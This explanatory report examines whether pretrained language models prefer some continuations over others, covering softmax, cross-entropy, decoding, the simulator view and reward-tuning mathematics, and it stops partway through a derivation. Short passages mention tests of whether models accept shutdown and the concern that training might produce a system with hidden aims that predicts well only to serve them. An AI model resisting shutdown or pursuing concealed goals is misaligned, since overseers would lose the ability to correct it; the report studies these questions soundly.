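# Whether a pretrained language model prefers some continuations of a text to others

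## What a pretrained model does, and three senses of preference

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to everything that might come next. Large language models are neural networks that learn these probabilities from enormous collections of text, mostly web pages, but also textbooks, academic papers and program code. Researchers call a model that has had only this training a pretrained model, or a base model. Developers make the chatbots that most people know by training a pretrained model further, so that it answers questions and follows instructions.

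A pretrained model ranks the possible continuations of any text from most to least probable. Researchers often call this ranking a preference. Whether they are right depends on where the ranking comes from and what counts as a preference.

### From tokens to continuations

The model works in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

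Pretraining adjusts the network's weights so that its probabilities fit real text, without anyone labelling continuations as good or bad. At each position in a document, the training procedure takes the probability the model gave to the token the author wrote and uses minus its natural logarithm as the loss. A token with probability 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The procedure then makes small changes to the weights to lower the average loss, which moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the training text.

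The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If "all" has probability 0.44, and "the" has probability 0.77 after "all", then "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Since products of many such numbers become tiny, researchers usually add logarithms instead. The log-probability of "all the" is −0.82 + (−0.26), or −1.08. Each further token multiplies the total by a number no greater than one, so longer strings tend to have lower probability regardless of their quality. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, encountered this effect when he trained small models on mathematical problems with both right and wrong solutions. In one condition, the wrong solutions received slightly more than half of the probability. They were also shorter, by 0.58 tokens on average,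 and much of their lead disappeared when he compared only solutions of equal length.

Now take an email that begins "Thanks for sending the draft. I read it last night and". Suppose that only three continuations are possible:

| | Continuation | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | it looks good to me. | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| B | I have a few comments on the second half. | 0.30 | −1.20 |
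| C | the totals in the table do not add up. | 0.20 | −1.61 |

The numbers are made up, and a real model would also give some probability to a vast number of other strings. All three continuations are valid, meaning that a competent writer could have written any of them there.

To produce text, a separate procedure has to choose tokens using these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it would produce A every time. Random sampling draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so over many runs A would appear in about half of the emails, B in three out of ten and C in two out of ten. Temperature sampling first divides the scores by a chosen number, the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, A's probability in the example rises to 0.66 and C's falls to 0.11; at a very high temperature, all three approach one third. Changing the temperature affects how far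 apart the three probabilities are, but not their order. Someone who saw only greedy output would find A in every one of a hundred emails and might conclude that the model strongly favors A, even though its probabilities for A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

### Three things the word can mean

A **probability ranking** is the order of continuations by the probability a model gives them, here A, B, C. Every language model has one for every prompt, and it can be read from the probabilities without further evidence. Some work on "preferences" in pretrained models measures this ranking. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) identifies a model's "favourite animal" from the probability of each animal's name after openings such as "My favorite animal is the". Because pretrained models do not follow instructions, the researchers rewrote questions as unfinished sentences, and they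 averaged the results across fifty of them. Averaging removes the quirks of any one sentence, but all fifty are first-person statements of fondness, so in a model with no further training the average mostly reflects which animals people name in such statements.

A **quality ranking** orders continuations by a criterion other than probability, such as correctness, effort or tone. The criterion comes from outside the model, and different criteria give different orders. If the totals in the draft are wrong, C is the most useful of the three replies, but A is probably the most polite. The claim that a model's probabilities follow such a criterion needs evidence from cases where frequency alone cannot explain the match.

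Comparing answers in pairs can make a model that only copies frequencies seem to prefer correct answers. Suppose a training text gives the right answer to a problem half of the time, and ten different wrong answers share the other half equally. A model that copied these frequencies would give the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.05, so it would rank the right answer above any single wrong one. Krestnikov therefore compared the right answer with all the possible wrong ones together, a test on which a pure copier scores 50 per cent. His 86-million-parameter models, the largest in the main experiment, scored 59.0 per cent when the errors were random. The same models put the right answer first in 87.4 per cent of pairs. They therefore leaned towards correct answers more than copying would explain, but much less than the pairwise result suggests. His smaller models showed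 no such lean.

A **goal-directed preference** is a stable disposition to bring about one outcome rather than another, across contexts and wordings. The fact that A is probable in one email is no evidence of such a preference. Better evidence would be that the model chooses the same outcome across changes in the wording, the order of the options, the surrounding task and the character speaking. It would also help if the choice had consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this standard. The study gave twenty instruction-following models pairs of tasks and had each model carry out the task it picked. At the same output length, the models picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative.

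Other results show that such choices can be misleading. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two baby names. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, took whichever name came first in 82 per cent of the comparisons, a very regular disposition that has little to do with names. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare countries on traits such as having "better vibes", and varied the job the model was doing (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video script, or no stated job). Across 300 combinations of model, trait and pair of jobs, changing the job shifted the choices significantly in 37 per cent, far more than paraphrasing or temperature did. When the models compared outcomes of many kinds, the order of the broad categories held,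 but the order within each category changed a good deal. Some change is compatible with having preferences, since a person may also write one thing for a newspaper and another for friends. But a choice measured under a single framing is little evidence of a stable preference.

All of these experiments used models with further training, because a forced-choice test needs a model that reliably answers in the form of a choice. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, began with pretrained models and first fine-tuned each one to put an option number where the answer belongs.

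### How the three come apart

A false continuation can be very probable if people often write it. The second half of a familiar proverb, for example, is very likely to follow the first even when the proverb is mistaken. Krestnikov tested this under controlled conditions by presenting each problem once with the right solution and once with an error that followed a single consistent rule. Models of all four sizes gave the right solution between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent of the probability, roughly what copying would produce after allowing for length. A false rule constructed differently did receive somewhat less probability, and he has no measured explanation for this. Results are similar for statements about the world. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025), the key words of both true and false statements generally got the highest probabilities,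 and those of fictional statements got lower ones. The paper's measurements serve as an index of how familiar a statement is.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that cleaner training text would not close the gap, because good textbooks deliberately include wrong answers. A textbook may set a question, give a tempting wrong answer and then explain the mistake. A pretrained model that has absorbed this pattern may continue a multiple-choice question with the wrong option and an explanation of why it is wrong, which is a perfectly good continuation of a textbook. Chan and colleagues found such passages in a pretraining collection, including one on a common mistake in applying supply and demand. They conclude that a pretrained model's output cannot be treated as a sincere attempt at the right answer. This seems correct for single outputs, but a model could still have a statistical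 lean towards correct answers of the kind that Krestnikov measured.

A pretrained model's probabilities can also reflect goals that the model doesn't have, because most text comes from somebody who wants something. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) shows a short story that the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, and David secretly wants the same job. In the model's completion, he writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story well, the model has to represent David's ambition. It would be odd to say the model shares that ambition, since a few lines later it may have to continue from Linda's side. The favourite animal example is similar. If a paragraph by a snake keeper came before "My favorite animal is the", one would expect "snake" to gain probability at the expense of "dog". The liking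 belongs to whichever character the text implies, so it can change when the character changes.

### Picking an answer or predicting one

For Anthropic's *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), researchers had language models write test questions, including some that asked whether the model was content to be switched off. Crowdworkers agreed with 90 to 100 per cent of the labels, so there was little doubt about what each answer meant. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader asked how anyone could know that a model had expressed a preference rather than just predicted which choice was "correct". Another participant thought prediction very likely, but still worried that the predictions became steadily more agent-like in larger models and with more training on human feedback. Others pointed out that the prompts presented the exchange as one between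 a human and an assistant, so the answers describe the assistant character.

Any continuation a pretrained model picks is a prediction, because the model was trained only to predict text. The pick could in principle also be a goal-directed preference. A single answer cannot settle whether it is, since the model would produce the same words either way. Settling it requires a text in which the expected continuation differs from the favoured outcome.

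Marks and colleagues compared the finished Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its pretrained version on text in which a user says a coin flip will decide which of two tasks the model must do. The text stops just before the result. In one version, heads means a simple problem about dice and tails means writing a script for poisoning a city's water supply. A pure predictor has no obvious reason to favour either result, but the finished model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across fifty variants, it gave the favoured outcome substantially more than half of the probability, while the pretrained version typically gave each outcome about 50 per cent.

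This is some of the most direct evidence that later training can add something prediction alone did not supply. However, it covers one model, and that model's developer ran the test. Marks and colleagues also leave open whether the system itself has acquired preferences or whether the traits of its assistant character leak into other text. The tasks came from a list of what the finished model liked and disliked, so the flat 50 per cent means only that the pretrained model did not share those likings. It might still have others that the coin test did not include.

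### Later training, and what "intrinsic" means

After pretraining, developers usually train the model further in several stages. In fine-tuning on demonstrations, the model still learns to predict the next token, but the text pairs instructions with good responses, and the loss counts only the response tokens. In preference tuning, each example holds a prompt, a favoured response and a rejected one, and training raises the log-probability of the favoured response relative to the rejected one. Some developers first train a reward model to score text, using thousands of ranked comparisons (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026), and then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers can also replace human judgement with automatic tests and reward the answers that pass. Blumer and colleagues list test suites for code, machine-checkable proofs in mathematics, and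 logic puzzles with known solutions as examples. In the email example, any of these stages could move C above A, and the new order would then reflect what the trainers rewarded.

In this report, a preference is *intrinsic* if the model has it after pretraining alone and the prompt did not supply it. A preference learned from the pretraining text counts, even if its origin was accidental. A preference found in a finished chatbot counts only once somebody has also found it in the pretrained version. Wang and colleagues call many of their models' preferences "emergent" because the training objectives do not easily explain them, but these preferences may not be intrinsic, since they could have appeared after pretraining.

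The prompt is harder to rule out as the source of a lean, because every probability a model gives depends on some preceding text, and a plain prompt is still a prompt. When Trhlik and colleagues left out the writing job, all five models shifted towards the countries of the Global North, compared with each model's own average across framings, so the bare question was itself a context that slanted the results. Prompts can also supply a whole character. Marks and colleagues recount that, before specialised training was common, researchers turned a pretrained model into a serviceable assistant by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. The model's helpfulness came from those conversations and would disappear without them. A lean counts as intrinsic only to the extent that it persists when the prompt changes in these ways.

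The line between pretraining and later training is also not perfectly sharp. Some developers end pretraining with a phase on a smaller selection of better text, often mathematics or code. Chan and colleagues still count this phase as pretraining because the text has no labels. Pretraining collections now also include machine-written text and descriptions of earlier chatbots, so a lean in a recent pretrained model may come partly from another model's preference tuning.

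## What next-token prediction ranks, in theory

A pretrained model learns from its training text only by reducing a single number, the average loss. One way to find out what its ranking of continuations means is to work out which probabilities would make that loss as small as possible.

### Copying gives the lowest loss

Take some text x. Let p(y) be the share of writers who, having written x, go on with y, and let q(y) be the probability the model gives y. Whenever a writer goes on with y, the model's loss is −ln q(y). The average over all writers, which statisticians call the cross-entropy, is

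L = −Σ p(y) ln q(y)

where the sum runs over every possible continuation. Subtracting Σ p(y) ln p(y) and adding it back splits the loss in two:

L = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

The sum that contains only p is the entropy of the data. It measures how much writers vary, and no change to the model affects it. The sum that contains q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the data. It is zero when q(y) equals p(y) for every continuation and positive otherwise. It cannot be negative because ln t ≤ t − 1, so minus the divergence, Σ p(y) ln [q(y) / p(y)], is at most Σ q(y) − Σ p(y), which is at most zero. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the writers' frequencies, and it then equals the entropy.

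Suppose writers continue a text with A in 60 per cent of cases, B in 30 per cent and C in 10 per cent. The table compares four models. A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural.

| Model | A | B | C | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the writers | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Favours A more than writers do | 90% | 5% | 5% | 1.26 |
| Treats all three alike | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.10 |
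| Puts C first | 10% | 30% | 60% | 1.79 |

Favouring the most common continuation, A, more than writers do adds 0.36 nats to the loss. This increase grows without limit as A's probability approaches 100 per cent, because some writers still continue with B or C, and the logarithm of their probabilities approaches minus infinity. Ranking C first increases the loss most, even if C is the most useful thing to write. Usefulness, truth and tone affect the loss only by affecting how often people write something.

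The result also holds for longer continuations, because if a model matches the writers' frequencies at every token, the product of its token probabilities matches the frequency of the whole string. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines a language model as a distribution that weights strings by how probable they are in a language, and notes that the true distribution is unknown for any natural language. Nobody can find this true distribution, p, by counting, since almost any text longer than a few sentences occurs once or never. p describes what writers would do if the same opening came up many times, and a model has to estimate it from texts that are only similar.

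Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, avoided this problem by generating their training text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss. For one artificial grammar, it was 3.196. A model that reached this loss would still be unable to predict the next token with certainty at most positions, but it would have nothing left to learn about how frequently each token comes next.

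### Wording, length and common mistakes

Even a perfect copy of these frequencies would be a poor guide to quality, partly because people can say the same thing in many ways. Suppose 60 per cent of people accept an invitation for Friday, with 15 per cent each writing "Yes", "Sure", "Of course" and "I'll be there". Another 25 per cent decline with "Sorry, no", and the remaining 15 per cent with "I can't make it". The most probable reply is then "Sorry, no", although most people accept.

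Researchers call this surface-form competition. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, illustrate it with "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", which split the probability of one event between them. The obvious remedy is to add up the probabilities of all strings with the same meaning, but that requires deciding which strings those are. Wagner and Abend point out that it is unclear which strings "probably heads" should be grouped with.

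Length distorts the order further. Suppose a careful reply has forty tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and a curt one has five tokens, each with a probability of 0.2. Their log-probabilities are −27.7 and −8.0, which makes the curt reply about 350 million times as probable. This gap is hardly evidence that the careful reply is worse, because there are vastly more strings of forty tokens than of five, and they have to share the available probability. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens gives −0.69 and −1.61, which puts the careful reply first. That ordering may be better for many purposes, but it depends on the researcher's choice of correction for length, and a different correction could give another.

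Common errors, such as a mistaken proverb, rank high too, and a model that ranked the truth above them would have a higher loss. Omissions can also lead a model to rank a falsehood above the truth, even when no writer believes the falsehood. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

Their other example concerns the shape of the Earth. In a 2022 survey of American adults, about 80 per cent believed that the Earth is round, 10 per cent believed that it is flat, and 10 per cent were unsure. A model that reproduced these shares would assert in one conversation out of ten that the Earth is flat, without indicating that most people disagree. Wagner and Abend would prefer a single answer that describes the spread of opinion and says where the evidence points. That answer is clearly better,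 but it may be quite an improbable string, since few people answer a simple question this way.

### How a ranking becomes a choice

Greedy decoding always picks the highest-ranked token. It picks A whether the probabilities of A, B and C are 60, 30 and 10 per cent or 34, 33 and 33 per cent.

Random sampling reproduces the 60/30/10 split over many runs. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. The model's weights stay the same, so the increasingly consistent choice of the most likely token comes from the program that picks the tokens.

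Greedy decoding is still the right rule for some purposes, such as guessing which continuation a particular writer used. Always guessing A is right 60 per cent of the time, while guessing at random according to the model's probabilities is right 46 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). Being right as often as possible therefore requires a different output from minimizing loss. Training with a reward is closer to the guessing task. As Wagner and Abend note, a reward is given for a single response, so a model would get the most reward by giving all its probability to the highest-scoring one. In practice, developers add a penalty that stops it from going that far.

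Greedy decoding doesn't reliably find the most probable continuation either. Suppose 60 per cent of replies begin with "I" and 40 per cent with "Thanks". After "I", writers continue in ten equally common ways, so each complete reply has a probability of 0.06. After "Thanks", nine out of ten writers stop, so the one-word reply has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with "I" and ends with a reply one-sixth as probable as "Thanks". Its output therefore isn't evidence of which continuation the model ranks first, unless the continuation is a single token.

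### A biased coin with several right answers

Wagner and Abend mainly argue that people treat a model's probabilities as answers to different questions, even though those questions have different answers. Their example is a coin that lands heads more often than tails. For illustration, suppose it lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and people writing about coin tosses mention heads in 80 per cent of cases.

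| What the probability of "heads" should match | Ideal value |
|---|---|
| How often writers write "heads" (the source distribution) | 0.8 |
| How often the coin lands heads (the event distribution) | 0.6 |
| The best single guess, when only accuracy counts (the best response) | 1.0 |

Pretraining pushes the model towards 0.8. It would push towards 0.6 only if the training text consisted of accurate reports of tosses, which is rarely the case. Wagner and Abend cite work by Gupta and colleagues in which models leaned towards heads even when the prompt described the coin as fair. People's writing habits would be enough to produce this lean, even though it looks like a preference for heads.

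The value a copying model should give also depends on the situation that the text describes. Wagner and Abend imagine a writer who has beliefs about the coin and some rule f for turning beliefs into words, such as reporting what happened, guessing the likeliest outcome, or lying. The probability of a continuation is then an average over the rules the writer might be following:

p(y | x) = Σ p(f | x) × (probability that rule f produces y)

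If the text shows that the narrator saw the toss and always reports truthfully, the ideal probability of "heads" is 0.6. If a gambler who knows the coin is biased has to call the toss in advance, the ideal probability is close to 1, because such a gambler would nearly always call heads. So a model can give one answer almost all of its probability just by copying people, and a sharply peaked distribution is weak evidence that the model has moved away from the frequencies in its training text.

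Asking a model about continuations requires similar care. Hu and Levy (2023) compared two ways of testing whether "is" or "are" should follow "The keys to the cabinet". They measured the model's probabilities for the next word after that phrase, and they also quoted the phrase and asked the model which continuation was most likely. They expected a perfect model to give the same probabilities both times. Wagner and Abend disagree, and they seem to be right on this point. If 70 per cent of writers use "are", its probability in the sentence itself should be 0.7. But "are" is also the correct answer to the question, so its probability there should be near 1.

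For the same reason, a pretrained model could give reply A the highest probability in an email, yet continue with "C" after a question about which reply is most useful. These results would be consistent, because the model's probabilities in the email rank the replies by how likely they are, while its answer to the question expresses a ranking by quality.

Wagner and Abend recommend this second route, having the model state a probability in its answer, for finding out how likely an event is. They concede that these stated probabilities are often badly calibrated, but say they are still better than those taken from the tokens. Their position paper describes what ideal models should output and leaves open how close any given model comes. Its treatment of answers as best responses also fits chatbots better than pretrained models. A pretrained model continuing a question copies the people who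 answer such questions, who are partly trying to be right and partly repeating what they have heard.

A model could assign the word "heads" any of the three probabilities without having a goal that the coin land heads, so none of these values is a goal-directed preference.

### The simulator view

Wagner and Abend's average over rules applies equally well to kinds of writer. For example, a film review might begin "I saw it last night and it was", with 60 per cent of the people who write this being admirers of the film and 40 per cent detractors. Admirers continue with "wonderful" 40 per cent of the time and "dull" 2 per cent, and detractors do the reverse. A copying model then gives "wonderful" a probability of 25 per cent and "dull" 17 per cent. If "I nearly walked out." is added at the start, and detractors write this nine times as often as admirers, "dull" rises to 35 per cent and "wonderful"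 falls to 7. Every person in the example has a firm opinion of the film, but the model's ranking shows only which opinion is more common among people who would have written the text so far.

In 2022, the pseudonymous writer Janus described models trained on prediction as simulators, which became the usual name for this picture. On this view, a pretrained model reproduces writers and characters who have preferences but has none itself. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a post that builds on Janus's work, describes such models as sorting outcomes by how likely they are, not by how good they are for any purpose. Given a text in which somebody wants a lot of paperclips, such a model would describe the person buying them at a shop, since that is what usually happens. A system that preferred more paperclips to fewer would look for a more drastic way to get them.

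The way pretraining works gives the view some support, because the model is scored on text that already exists and its prediction can't change the next word. The same post contrasts this with forecasts that affect their own truth, such as a share price prediction that traders act on. A model scored on such forecasts could lower its loss by pushing events towards whatever is easy to predict. A model scored only on existing text can't lower its loss this way, and would tend to predict less accurately if it allowed for effects its predictions don't have.

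Some evidence also comes from behaviour. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which pretrained models matched the spread of people's survey answers more closely than chatbots did. Chatbots tended to give the same few answers whichever person the prompt asked them to imitate. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that models with later training can recognise when they are producing a text themselves, but pretrained models cannot. We would expect both results if pretrained models lacked a settled character of their own, but the results don't establish that such models lack preferences, because a system could have preferences without recognising its own writing.

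How much the view explains is open to dispute. One objection is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. If a web page lists the product of two large primes followed by the primes themselves, the person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model predicting the page from left to right would have to factorise the product. "Simulation" would then be a misleading description of the calculation inside the model, even if it described the output well. A more serious doubt, raised in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, is that training might produce a system with aims of its own that predicts text well because doing so serves those aims. The post gives some reasons to think this unlikely, but describes them as not strong. A low loss couldn't show whether training had produced such a system, because that system would also have a low loss.

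Another difficulty is that a pretrained model does not average evenly over all possible characters. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* makes this point about the simulator view in general. If nearly every writer shares a preference, the model will reproduce it after nearly every prompt and across many changes of wording. Most characters in most texts would rather avoid pain, for example. The simulator view still predicts that such a preference will reverse when the text makes clear that the character is unusual, so a preference that persisted even then would count against the view.

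### Where real models depart from the ideal

Everything so far applies to a model that has reached the lowest possible loss on text that represents what people write. Real models don't reach that loss, and their training text isn't fully representative, so they may have leanings that such a model would not.

The fit is imperfect, and the loss penalises some errors far more than others. Suppose two continuations have true probabilities of one in ten thousand and two in ten thousand. A model that swaps these probabilities has an average loss only 0.00007 nats higher. Training therefore does very little to correct the order of rare continuations, and almost every continuation of some length is rare. Errors in mid-range probabilities can also add little to the loss. Krestnikov's largest models lean towards correct solutions, favouring them 59 per cent of the time against the 50 per cent that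 copying would give. If that lean were the same on every problem, it would add less than 0.02 nats per problem. Small but systematic leanings like this can persist through training because removing them would lower the loss so little.

The training algorithm can also favour some solutions over others with the same loss. In the artificial languages that Liu and colleagues constructed, models with almost the same loss differed in how well they did on other tasks. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and models that kept training after the loss stopped falling did better than those that stopped. The researchers also proved that a standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, drifts towards "flat" solutions, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Flatter models were generally more useful for those tasks.

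These models showed little sign of a preference that comes from the algorithm. On text like their training text, they all gave probabilities close to the true ones, so they ranked continuations in nearly the same order. They differed in their internal representations, which Liu and colleagues measured by training a small classifier on top or by fine-tuning the whole model. Their rankings could well differ on unfamiliar text, where the training loss does not determine the probabilities, but the researchers left most questions about such text for later work. They also judged in 2022 that training to the minimum loss on real, large-scale data still required too much computation, so a real model's ranking probably reflects both an imperfect fit and the algorithm's tendencies.

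Developers' decisions about what to train on have a much more direct effect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes how developers usually prepare web pages for training by extracting the text, identifying its language, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. Each step changes the frequencies that the model learns to copy. If a filter keeps a share s(y) of the texts that contain continuation y, the new frequencies are proportional to p(y) × s(y). In the 60/30/10 example, a filter might discard two thirds of the texts with A, perhaps because A is a stock phrase typical of spam. The split would then become 33/50/17, with B first. The model's probability ranking would partly reflect the developers' quality ranking, even without any training on preferences.

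A filter can select for things its designers didn't intend. *Gaperon* (2025) describes French and English models with up to 24 billion parameters, whose developers chose training text for its linguistic quality. This improved the models' general writing more than their scores on standard tests. The developers also found that quality filters can unintentionally let more test questions into the training text. A model trained on such text may rank the right answers to those questions very highly, but that would be little evidence of whether it favours right answers to other questions.

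Finally, people no longer write all of the text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to train models. After correcting for errors in their detection software, they estimated that about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. Before 2022 the share was close to zero. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share was 27.5 per cent on the least connected sites and 11.6 per cent on the best connected.

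Older collections contain far less chatbot text. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counted the phrase "as an AI language model" in two public pretraining collections. It never occurred in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, which dates from 2020, and it occurred 0.28 times per billion tokens in the later Dolma collection. In the example conversations used for training after pretraining, it occurred more than 2,600 times per billion. Counting one phrase misses most chatbot text, which rarely includes such a statement, but the counts do suggest that these older collections gave models few examples of chatbots to copy.

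A model trained on recent web text learns partly from text that chatbots wrote. Suppose people continue a text in the 60/30/10 proportions, and chatbots, after training on human ratings, continue it 90/5/5. If chatbots wrote 24 per cent of the training text, a model that copied the mixture perfectly would give A 67 per cent, B 24 and C 9. The real effect could be larger or smaller, since Visokay and colleagues counted pages rather than words, included pages that a person wrote and a model only edited, and looked at the web before developers filter it. Either way, such a model would favour A more than people do, and that lean would count as intrinsic even though it began with what human raters liked in an earlier chatbot.

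## Whether a model's probabilities contain a reward

When developers tune a model with a reward, a short formula describes how its ranking of continuations changes. The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate, from a model's probabilities, a reward that would have produced them. For a pretrained model, that reward ranks continuations exactly as the probabilities do. Some researchers still conclude from this calculation that pretraining alone teaches a model which continuations are better.

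### How a reward changes the ranking

Suppose a reward r(y) scores each continuation y. As noted earlier, training on the reward alone would push a model to give all its probability to the top-scoring continuation. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. Developers commonly prevent it with a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it was before this training. If q₀(y) is the reference model's probability for y and q(y) is the tuned model's, training tries to maximise

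J = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / q₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is a KL divergence between the two models, and the weight β sets its price. To find the best q, define

t(y) = q₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the values of t add up to one. Rearranging gives r(y) = β ln [t(y)/q₀(y)] + β ln Z. When this replaces r(y) in J, the terms containing q₀ cancel:

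J = β ln Z − β Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / t(y)]

Only the last sum depends on q. It is another KL divergence, so it is lowest when q equals t. The best tuned model therefore gives each continuation its original probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

In the email example, the pretrained model gave "it looks good to me" (A) a probability of 0.50, "I have a few comments" (B) 0.30 and "the totals do not add up" (C) 0.20. Suppose a reward for useful criticism is 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C.

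| | Reward | Old probability | New, β = 1 | New, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

At β = 1, each point of reward multiplies a continuation's probability by 2.72 before rescaling, and the order reverses. At β = 5, the factor is only 1.22, and the order stays the same. C overtakes A once β falls below about 2.2. A tuned model can therefore still give the highest probability to the continuation with the lowest reward. Greedy decoding from the β = 5 model would produce A every time, as it did before tuning.

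The penalty is also why the β = 1 model doesn't always choose C. Always choosing C would give a reward of 2 minus a penalty of 1.61, for a total of 0.39. Leaving the model unchanged scores 0.70, and the probabilities in the table score 1.03.

### Tuning as conditioning

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, which updates beliefs on new evidence by multiplying the prior probability of each possibility by how well it fits the evidence, and then rescaling. Here the prior is the reference model's probability for each text, and exp(r/β) stands in for how well the text fits the evidence.

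If we draw thousands of emails from the pretrained model and keep all those with C, 37 per cent of those with B and 14 per cent of those with A, the remaining emails contain A, B and C in the proportions 18, 29 and 53, the same as after tuning with β = 1. The shares we keep are exp(r − 2) for the three rewards. Subtracting 2 keeps the shares from exceeding 100 per cent and makes no difference after rescaling. The quality filter described earlier uses the same arithmetic.

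On this reading, tuning selects among continuations that the pretrained model could already produce. This fits the simulator view, since the tuned model behaves like the pretrained model continuing a text whose reader approves of the result. Lowering the penalty weight β counts the same evidence more times, so tuning with β = 0.5 is equivalent to conditioning twice at β = 1, and tuning with β = 0.01 is equivalent to conditioning a hundred times. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise describes the update under a strong penalty as modest.

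The proof by Korbak and colleagues sets β to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version for any β and notes that the result was already known in work on control. The result describes the optimum, which real training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that using an explicit penalty often differs little from stopping training early at a chosen KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account does not explain why the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence during tuning.

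### Reading a reward from two models

Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln [q(y) / q₀(y)] + a constant

At β = 1, the log-ratios between the new and old probabilities are −1.03 for A, −0.03 for B and 0.97 for C. They are spaced one point apart, like the original rewards. For any two models that give every continuation some probability, the log-ratio is a reward that would turn one into the other, whether or not anybody used a reward to train them.

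Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method of preference tuning, relies on this. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) explains that DPO needs no separate reward model. DPO raises the log-ratio of the favoured response relative to that of the rejected one, and the constant cancels because both responses answer the same prompt.

A reward inferred this way depends on the baseline, q₀. The next table compares the pretrained model's probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 with three baselines, using β = 1 and omitting the constant.

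| Baseline for A / B / C | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.41 | −0.11 | −0.51 |
| 0.50 / 0.30 / 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | −0.34 | 0.41 | 0.69 |

The same model appears to favour A, none of the three, or C, depending on the row. In the last row, C ranks first because the model gives it twice the probability that the baseline does, although C is still the least probable of the three.

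The baseline can also reverse the effect of length. In an earlier example, a careful reply of forty tokens had a log-probability of −27.7 and a curt one of five tokens had −8.0. If the baseline is a program that picks every token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, its log-probability for a reply falls by 10.8 with each token. The log-ratio is then about 405 for the careful reply and 46 for the curt one, so the careful reply scores much higher.

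For a tuned model, the natural baseline is the same model before tuning. The log-ratio of the two models' probabilities then shows what the tuning changed, down to single words such as the names of values. A pretrained model has no equally natural baseline, because its training started from random weights. To find a reward in a pretrained model alone, a researcher has to supply the baseline, either explicitly or through the method's assumptions.

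### The claim that pretraining already yields a reward

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a reward model that works for many kinds of text. They call its output the endogenous reward. They treat writing as a series of decisions in which the writer looks at the text so far, s, and chooses the next token, a.

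The theory of such decisions uses a quantity called the soft Q-value, Q(s, a). It is the reward for choosing a now plus the most that the writer can expect to collect afterwards, including a bonus for keeping the choices varied. With the weight of this bonus set to 1, the best way of writing chooses each token with probability

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b)

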